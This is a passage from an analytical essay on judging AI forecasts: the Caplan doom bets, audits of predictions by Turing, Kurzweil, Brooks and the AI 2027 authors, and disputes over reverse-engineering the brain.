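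In January 2017 Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity, agreed on terms that avoid the first problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately (Caplan, 2017). If AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. The upfront payment lets Yudkowsky use the money before the world ends, if he is right.

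The two men wrote careful terms for such a small bet. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. If consumer price statistics become unusable, they will agree on another index or ask a third party. Caplan's claim passes to his heirs, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if they inherited more than $200 from him. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. That clause affects only who is recorded as the winner, because Caplan couldn't collect. He remarked that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

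Nobody else took the same bet for nine years. Then, in April, Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had paid Greg Colburn $250. Colburn will owe him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

The terms imply a probability of doom above which Colburn gains. Call his probability *p*, and suppose that money could earn him a real return of *r* a year, meaning a return above inflation, for the *T* years until settlement. He receives $250 now. With probability 1 − *p* the world survives and he owes $500, which is equivalent to 500/(1 + *r*)^*T* dollars today. He gains if

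250 > (1 − *p*) × 500/(1 + *r*)^*T*, or *p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T*/2.

If the real return is zero, *p* must be above 50%. At 5% a year, over the 3.7 years from April 2026, it must be above about 40%. Caplan gains if his own probability is below the same threshold. The earlier bet had about 13 years to run, and its threshold was much more sensitive to the rate of return:

| Real return per year | Yudkowsky gains if *p* is above | Colburn gains if *p* is above |
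|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 39% |

An investment of $100 earning 5.5% a year doubles in 13 years, so Caplan described the 2017 wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The Colburn bet is stronger evidence of beliefs, because doubling money from April 2026 to 2030 would take a real return of about 21% a year.

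These thresholds assume that the debtor will repay. One reader of Caplan's first announcement pointed out that Yudkowsky might default, and another thought the main risk was that the two men or their estates would forget. If Caplan thinks there is a 10% chance that Colburn won't repay even if the world survives, at a 5% return Caplan gains only if his probability of doom is below about 33%. The pessimist benefits only if he spends the money before the world ends instead of setting it aside for repayment.

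The economist Scott Sumner asked under the same post how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. He answered that two well-known people were putting their predictions on record, and financially that is most of the difference. Caplan used the comparison against the pessimists in 2026, writing that he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as they would if they took their view seriously.

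This is a reasonable challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but not to everyone who is worried. For a person who values a dollar equally now and in 2030 and can borrow at 8% above inflation, a 3.7-year loan is worthwhile only if they put the probability of doom above about 25%. Someone who puts it at 10% may be very frightened and still have no reason to borrow. Even someone who puts it at 90% might borrow only a modest amount, because a huge debt would ruin them if doom did not come.

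Yudkowsky's motives for betting were unusual too. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, including one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky wrote that he was trying to exploit Caplan's winning streak to save the world, and that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", so the 2017 odds are not a reliable measure of how likely he thought doom was.

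### What refusing a bet shows

In July 2017 Caplan himself turned down a bet. Hanson had cited a survey of how people rate the mental capacities of various beings, including a robot. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that, if the survey were extended to include expressive robot characters such as those in the television series *Westworld*, people would see them as creatures to avoid hurting. Caplan assumed the offer was aimed at him because he had criticised Hanson's work on brain emulations, which Hanson calls "ems". On Econlib, he gave three reasons for declining.

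First, Caplan put little trust in papers on so odd a topic, even taken together, because he expected only unusual researchers to choose it. A reader named Tiago replied that this was a reason to accept the bet, since a careful new survey would expose a biased result. Tiago is right if the new survey would be better, but if the same kind of researchers ran it, Caplan could expect to lose the money even if he was right about ems.

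He also rejected Hanson's interpretation of the paper, and so saw little connection between the survey and how humans would treat ems. His last reason was that survey answers may not predict behaviour. Most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat, he wrote, and he expected a wider gap between answers and behaviour for ems. This seems to me his best reason, because the survey could favour Hanson even if he were wrong about what they disagreed on.

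Caplan then proposed bets he would take. One was that no country with more than 10 million people will give any AI the right to quit its job. Another was that the United States will not extend the 13th Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay him at once, and Caplan would owe Hanson if either prediction failed while both men were alive. Prepayment has a different purpose here, because Caplan was in effect betting on "never". No date can prove that, so he could collect only in advance. Hanson would also have had good reason to hesitate, because he would lose if ems were treated well but arrived after he or Caplan had died. Joshua Fox did accept a related bet from Hanson.

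An observer can therefore learn more from a refusal that comes with reasons and a counter-offer than from a bet. A bare refusal is harder to interpret. Hanson advised people to decline odd bets from strangers, because the offer itself suggests a trick in the wording. Some people also dislike risk, and the same stake is a bigger risk for a poorer person. If the value of money rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, someone with $20,000 should accept a $10,000 bet at even odds only if they are at least 63% sure of winning. Someone with $1 million needs to be barely more than 50% sure. In response to worries about the rich, Hanson said that those who bet carelessly will lose their riches, but that takes many bets, not a single wager between two people.

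People may also bet against their own beliefs as insurance. Hanson's example is a company that develops cold fusion and bets that cold fusion is impossible, so it loses less if the science fails. An AI researcher whose salary and shares depend on rapid progress could sensibly bet on slow progress for the same reason. If that researcher declines to bet on rapid progress, it may only be because enough of their money already depends on it.

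Smaller stakes reduce these problems but make a bet a less convincing show of sincerity. Silas Barta, another reader of Caplan's 2017 post, mocked the idea of showing sincerity about the weightiest matters with sums that are trivial over 13 years. The publicity Caplan and Yudkowsky each got was probably worth more than the $100 stake. But publicity also makes losing worse, since everyone who heard about the bet can find out who lost.

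Hanson told people who are too cautious to bet that almost anyone can risk $10 a year, which is enough to build up a record. He suggested that if they fear the record more than losing $10, they should sound less sure of themselves. That criticism is fair to someone who insists on a date for strong AI but rejects every version of the bet, at any odds and for any stake, though not to someone who has turned down just one offer.

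## Audits of past predictions about machine intelligence

Most people who predicted intelligent machines never bet on it, but many published a date. Several people have since graded collections of these predictions, and their results depend heavily on which predictions they included and how they graded them.

### Turing, Simon and Newell

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of about 10⁹ binary digits would play it so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Unlike many later forecasts, this one has an event, a rough date and a pass mark.

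Turing was right about the memory. An ordinary home computer in 2000 had 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes. But no program at the time could play the game as well as he had predicted. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, though it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and its ignorance. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, produced better evidence in 2025. In their five-minute tests, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character. By that measure, Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late.

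In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published four predictions for the next ten years, none of which came true by 1968.

| Prediction for 1968 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, if beating the champion in a match counts |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra |
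| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not yet |

The chess prediction is the easiest to score, and it took 39 years to come true instead of ten. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as "important" and on whether the program has to think of the theorem itself, since people had posed the Robbins conjecture in the 1930s. Simon and Newell also didn't say which critics would judge the music, so that prediction could have come true early or could still be unmet, depending on the critics chosen.

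### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people may remember them for being wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if the predictor dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He had to guess when the wording was ambiguous. For example, "within thirty years" puts AI 30 years away if it is a deadline, but 15 years away if it is a range.

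Gaps of fifty years between the predictions were common. The largest cluster, 34 of the 95 predictions, put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work sound relevant but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. The data can't show whether this was the motive. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

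They also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. Their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column recording how each person reached the prediction, which had "expert authority" as one of eight possible answers. In the same post, which also appeared as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Grace notes that 62 entries have that label, the same as the number of experts in the paper. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

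Armstrong then compared four groups of predictors by occupation:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | 75 years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but people who work on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may know more about AGI, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists this selection effect as one of only two plausible sources of substantial bias. The other is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

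A survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie suggests how large the publication effect might be. In the early 1970s, most of the computer scientists he asked thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. He questioned about ten times as many people as are known to have published a prediction before 1980, yet his survey seems to count as only one entry among the 95. The published dates from that time therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was. The 95 also leave out everyone who said "never", because they gave no date.

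Armstrong and Sotala found the same cluster among 15 predictions that had already failed, and they suspected that newer predictions shared the old biases. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed. A forecast made in 1980 for 2040 could not be among the 15, however bad it was.

They also had a reason for distrust that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks, can break a problem into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of AI typically does it once or twice and doesn't find out for decades whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can estimate hard work fairly well but not insight. Studios release video games roughly when they say they will, whereas mathematicians seldom try to predict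 when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who argues that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed is treating the whole problem as hard work, and needs to show that no new insight is required. Armstrong and Sotala thought whole brain emulation was one of the few cases where anyone had shown this convincingly.

### Kurzweil's marks for Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 of 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong, and combined the first two groups to claim 86% accuracy. In another self-assessment, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he passed 102 of 108 predictions. The programmer Dan Luu notes that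 others often repeat the 86% figure, including Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis.

Stuart Armstrong asked other people to assess the predictions in the same book. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reports that nine volunteers rated 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, working through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020, he repeated the exercise by asking 34 volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown.

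| Graders | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

In Kurzweil's row, the first figure covers "entirely" and "essentially" correct, and the missing 12% is "partially correct".

Kurzweil defends some near misses by saying that he specified decades, not years. Timing probably explains little of the gap, though, because Armstrong told the volunteers for *Assessing Kurzweil* to mark the 2009 predictions as of 2011, which allowed two extra years.

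The wording matters more, as Kurzweil's prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" shows. He marks it correct because people carry phones in their pockets and wear iPods as pins. He also says that most portable computers have no keyboard, counting cameras and music players as computers. Armstrong told his volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. This is a better rule, since a forecast can only help people who read it beforehand. A clothing company that believed the clothing prediction in 1999 would have started sewing computers into shirts, but people ended up carrying them in their pockets.

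The volunteers may have been biased too. One reader suggested that they didn't know how far some technologies had already spread, and that they were bound to be less charitable to Kurzweil than he was to himself. Some predictions could be read either generously or strictly. The 2019 graders disagreed most about a claim that computation was "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* couldn't work out what Kurzweil meant by a prediction about employees acquiring skills.

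Armstrong also had to decide what counted as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil a score of 50%. As a single prediction, it would be false, or perhaps weakly true. Splitting can also lower his score. On the 2019 list, all the graders agreed on only five statements. They marked all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike projected images, so one large mistake about that technology counted against Kurzweil five times.

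Scores also depend on whether graders give partial credit. One reader re-marked some of the predictions Armstrong had graded and gave Kurzweil a score of 10–20%, compared with more than 50% from Armstrong. The reader thought the main reason was that Armstrong marked a prediction "weakly true" if most of it was right, while the reader required every part to be right.

None of these percentages measures Kurzweil's skill. Armstrong argued that even 30% is much better than chance, but nobody has worked out what chance would be for such varied claims. His instructions did not penalize trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as a success. It would be fairer to compare Kurzweil's predictions with other people's forecasts from 1999. Armstrong suspects that most of those forecasts would have been much less accurate about 2019, and he may be right, but he had none to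 mark.

Kurzweil also predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Other predictions came true for reasons that had little to do with his theory of accelerating technology. For example, he expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019, which was false until the 2020 pandemic. These gradings did not cover his dates for reverse-engineering the brain or passing the Turing test.

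### A sceptic keeps score

Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions that can be checked. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases closely, including two by philosophers critical of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, neither of whom set a deadline. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to the program Mac Hack. His defenders could say that he had not been wrong, because he had described existing programs rather than making a forecast.

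On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. In some, he predicted that it would happen by a given year, and he labelled a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

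In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his list of predictions has held up well but was "a little too optimistic", although many readers thought it very pessimistic in 2018. He predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as a success, but admits that he had no idea it would be them and was lucky with the date. That seems generous, since they are a product of deep learning. He also expected the popular press to start running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. A few articles would satisfy that wording, even though the era was not over.

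Brooks reviewed the list again this summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), grading seven more predictions before their dates, which run from 2026 to 2028. He counts the six "no earlier than" predictions as correct, and they look safe. For instance, he had said electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and they made up less than 8.5% in 2025. The seventh prediction, that private companies would fly customers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, is a miss. One of the two companies in the business is building new vehicles and the other has paused its flights. Brooks first says events have guaranteed that he was right, but a few paragraphs later he concedes that he was too optimistic.

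A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. Brooks predicted that robots able to help elderly people wash, get out of bed and use the toilet would not arrive before 2028. He now thinks they are much further away and that he was far too optimistic about research funding, yet his prediction still counts as correct, and would even if the robots never arrived. A long list of such successes shows that the enthusiasts of 2018 expected progress too soon, but it is little evidence of whether Brooks chose good dates.

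The entries with both an earliest and a latest year are better tests of his forecasting. The spaceflight prediction was one of these, with a window of 2022 to 2026. He also predicted that between 2027 and 2031 a major city would ban human drivers from part of the city to make room for driverless cars. He now says that prediction is in grave danger because almost no city has considered such a ban.

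In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened early but not in the form people had promised. His main example is the taxi company Waymo. Its cars appear to drive themselves, but staff can send them instructions remotely, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks therefore wants to claim that he was right about driverless taxis. The distinction is real, but he applies it less consistently than an outside judge would have. For his prediction that such taxis would not serve 50 large US cities before 2028, he accepts remote help and rules out only safety drivers. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten this year, so the looser definition poses little risk to that prediction. Under the same definition, though, his prediction that no driverless taxi would offer arbitrary pick-up points in a major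 city before 2032 looks wrong.

Brooks says 19 of his predictions are still open. He marked five of them "not in my lifetime", and he cannot claim those as correct until he is 95.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts have shorter deadlines, so graders can check them while people still remember what they meant. Jessica Taylor collects AI predictions every year and marks those that have come due. In *2025 in AI predictions*, most of the forecasts about that year were too optimistic about AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Taylor marks this mostly false. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this "false in the relevant sense" and does not accept the number of lines as a measure, so a judge who counted lines might have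 disagreed.

Doubters did better on Taylor's list, but they also made mistakes. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, correctly predicted that no system would solve more than four of an agreed set of tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor expected in 2023 that AI would still fail a kind of word puzzle that is easy for humans, and she marks herself wrong for underestimating language models. She warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from AI, so the misses on her list don't show that forecasters in general were too optimistic. Her true-or-false marks also ignore probabilities, so a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025 counts as false.

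In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026 they compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and scored each as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would stretch to 32, and the rapid advance that the scenario puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

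The 65% figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought less important than what AI systems could do, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories. Depending on the details, this gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the method that made their own scenario look worse, which is a reason to trust that choice.

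They graded the scenario's descriptive passages more favorably, judging most to be on schedule, but admitted that some had already been true when they wrote them. They also noted that the scenario was clearly wrong to put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, since the real lead was two months at most. Other passages are nearly impossible to grade. As one reader pointed out, nobody can grade a claim that a model is safely "aligned" until something goes wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions compare influential forecasting models with outcomes, and an outside judge would help most with passages like these.

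Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In 2020 she built a model of when transformative AI would arrive, based on estimates of spending, computer prices and improvements in algorithms. The writer Scott Alexander later compared these estimates with the record and found that she had been close on spending and prices, but had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Checking each estimate separately showed where the model had failed, which checking only its final date could not have done.

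In January 2026 Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She assessed all ten predictions as of 13 August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), the blog where she writes.

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not yet |
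| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not yet |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet, but close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as two named favourites | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

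Cotra left much of the marking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable judged that an AI had probably organised a birthday party without anybody reporting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable also judged at first that AI had managed the four-minute film, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for a specific example improved the accuracy of the marking more than using a second model did.

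She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The table supports this only weakly. By 13 August, about 60% of the forecast period had passed. If AI had been equally likely to achieve each task in any month, she should have expected it to achieve about 3.1 of the five easier tasks and 0.6 of the five harder ones by then, or 3.7 in total. The actual number is close to that, between three and five, depending on how one counts the party and the mathematics paper. If she expected most of the successes late in the year, then AI is ahead of her schedule. She thinks it clearly is in mathematics. She also notes that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which are easier for AI.

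The mathematics paper shows how much one doubtful verdict can matter. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She called the prediction beaten "in spirit". If nothing else changes before the end of the year and neither the paper nor the party counts, her average Brier score for the ten forecasts will be 0.16, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect from these probabilities. If the paper counts but the party doesn't, her score will be 0.22, because she gave the paper only a 20% chance.

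If the judge thinks the two verdicts are equally defensible, it is better to score the forecast both ways and take the average, which is 0.19, than to record the outcome as 0.5. Recording 0.5 gives a score of 0.165, almost as good as if the paper had not counted, because 0.5 is not far from 0.2.

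## Dated promises to reverse-engineer the human brain

Ray Kurzweil claims that scientists will reverse-engineer the human brain by about 2030. It is too early to judge that claim, but the deadlines for some other large promises about the brain have passed. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. An outsider can check the mouse map fairly easily but will struggle to decide whether Kurzweil was right.

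### The dispute of August 2010

In August 2010 Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of machine intelligence, and some press reports gave 2020 as his date for reverse-engineering the brain. The biologist PZ Myers responded with a furious article, which Gizmodo published as *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* with an introduction that repeated the 2020 date. But *How to Build a Brain Wrong* (2010), published by the science writer John Rennie on 17 August, quoted a *Wired* report that put the achievement two decades away. Kurzweil then confirmed that he had said two decades. He had given the same figure in May, in The Kurzweil Library's announcement *Kurzweil to discuss the brain at H+ Summit* (2010).

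In the reports, Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than people think. The human genome has three billion base pairs at two bits each, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by his count. Much of the genome is repetitive, so he reckoned that lossless compression could reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, and those 25 million bytes would be about a million lines of code. According to the *Wired* report, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that this might be enough to simulate a brain.

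Myers rejected the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools, and the brain as something that develops as cells interact with each other and their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists could not work out its function from its sequence and needed experiments to show that it takes part in a complex pathway that regulates how cells multiply. Deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating all of development, including every such interaction.

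Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome. He said his point was that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain's structure is repetitive, with a module of four neuron types recurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complex module recurring about a billion times in the cortex. *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) counters that nobody could learn the size of Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel chip, and that neurons of the same type differ in important ways that the genome doesn't specify.

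The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to figures that Mind Matters (2020) reproduces. Recording which neuron each connection leads to would take about 36 bits per connection, so a full list would need roughly 450 trillion bytes, 18 million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. The genome therefore can't contain the wiring diagram, though it can contain rules for growing one, with chance and experience settling the rest. Kurzweil may be right that these rules are short. But we can't infer from the size of the genome how long the work will take, because short rules can be very hard to work out from what they produce, and a simulation of an adult brain would also need whatever experience had added.

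The neurologist Steven Novella sided more with Myers in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He thought Kurzweil's limit made no sense, because there is no brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex, for instance, needs visual stimulation to organise itself. He also thought Myers had been too harsh. Kurzweil had a good example in the Human Genome Project, which seemed far behind schedule until faster technology let it finish years early. Novella's counterexample was speech recognition, where improvements in accuracy were getting smaller. Neural networks made speech recognition much better within a few years, which weakened that counterexample.

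Myers also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. He was right, but the word "complete" made the forecast very safe. He had also named predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence as an unsolved first step. In late 2020 the program AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins without simulating how they fold.

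The wrong date made little difference to Myers's objection that Kurzweil had picked a date without measuring how much scientists already knew about the brain, how much they still needed to know, or how fast they were learning it. Myers said he didn't care about the difference between ten years and twenty. Exponential growth gives a date only if one also knows the starting point, the rate and the endpoint.

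Kurzweil also changed what he was predicting. In May 2010 he spoke of "fully modeling and simulating" the brain. In August he said only that scientists would understand its "basic principles of operation". When *Fortune* asked him in January 2013 about building a functioning artificial brain, he replied that he had consistently said 2029, according to *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013). A good theory of the brain might satisfy the August wording while a full simulation was still decades away. Novella pointed out that someone could have argued in 2010 that scientists already understood the brain's basic functions, which would let Kurzweil claim success whenever he liked. Because the wording varies, his supporters and critics could agree about the state of neuroscience in 2030 and still disagree about whether he was right.

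### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a more careful case against Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers, and that people could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, the point when machine intelligence is supposed to transform civilisation.

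His main reason was what he called the complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists understand about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. He didn't think scans would get around it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* summarises an article in which Allen and Greaves pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because simulating flight also requires knowing how the parts work together.

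Novella had described the same effect using made-up figures, with each 1% of progress ten times as hard as the last. If scientists' tools double in power every year, they take about 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful, so each further 1% takes about 3.3 years and the whole job takes about 330. If each step is only twice as hard as the last, the job takes 100 years. If all the steps are equally hard, as Novella thought they were for the genome, researchers do about half the work in the final year, and a project can look hopeless when it is nearly finished. Exponential progress in tools is compatible with all of these, so Kurzweil and Allen disagreed about how quickly the problem gets harder, which neither had measured.

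Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes an illustrative calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Even if computers kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, working through the interactions among 2 million neurons of the visual cortex would take on the order of 10 million years. Koch didn't conclude that the task was hopeless, though. Engineers group circuit components into modules, so they don't have to examine every possible interaction between the parts. If the brain is modular enough, its complexity would slow the work much less. Kurzweil had also appealed to modules, but Myers and Novella were right that he needed to show how much the copies of a module differ.

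Kurzweil answered Allen in the same magazine that month. He accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", meaning that researchers struggling with the next problem underestimate the tools that later researchers will have. He also repeated his argument that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks evolution specified each circuit individually, but it doesn't show that scientists will understand the circuits by any particular year.

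AI Impacts found Allen's case incomplete too. Slow progress and a long way to go don't show that scientists will miss a given date without estimates of the pace and the work remaining. Myers had made the same complaint about Kurzweil. Allen's argument has also weakened somewhat since 2011, because companies have built much more capable AI from scratch without a detailed understanding of the brain, though his doubts about neuroscience have held up better.

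### Markram's ten years

Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to build a biologically detailed simulation of a brain. In 2006 he said it would probably "outlive all of us", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. On 22 July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, "We can do it within 10 years", and said that the project would send a hologram to talk to the audience if it succeeded. New Atlas reported at the time that his team had simulated parts of a rat's brain, but that hardly explains why his estimate fell from more than a lifetime to a decade.

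The promise was easy to check because it involved a talking hologram at TED. Orbiter (2019) concluded on the tenth anniversary, "He did not succeed." A defender might reply that Markram said only that it "can" be done, and that he needed money he didn't yet have. He got a large budget in 2013, but even if the ten years are counted from then, he missed the 2023 deadline too.

The journalist John Horgan argued from the beginning that such promises were premature. In April 2010 Sejnowski wrote an optimistic article, *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, and Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* He compared two simulations that Sejnowski had described, one by Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM and one by Markram. Modha's team had simulated about as many neurons as a cat has, but Markram accused Modha of "mass deception" because those neurons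 were so simple. Horgan thought that Markram's more detailed simulation failed by the same standard. He likened both programs to the plastic brains that neuroscientists keep on their desks, which have all the right parts but can't think. Neither program had senses or muscles, and both produced activity like that of a brain asleep or having a seizure.

He argues more broadly, in Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, that neuroscientists don't know how electrical spikes in the brain represent information. If only the rate of spikes matters, the sequences 010101 and 100011, where 1 marks a spike, mean the same thing because each contains three spikes, but if the timing matters, they mean different things. A rate code has only seven possible messages over six time slots, from no spikes to six, while a timing code has 64. A simulation could therefore get every neuron's firing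 rate right and still lose most of the information. Some neuroscientists suspect that brains use several codes, and that hormones and genes process information as well.

This uncertainty undermines forecasts based on computer speed. Horgan showed that enthusiasts got their figures by assuming a quadrillion connections, ten spikes a second at each, and one computer operation per spike, which gives 10 quadrillion operations a second for the whole brain. The *Wired* report on Kurzweil's talk gave 36.8 quadrillion. The fastest supercomputers had passed both figures by 2016, but no one has since simulated a human brain, which supports Horgan's view that speed was not the main obstacle.

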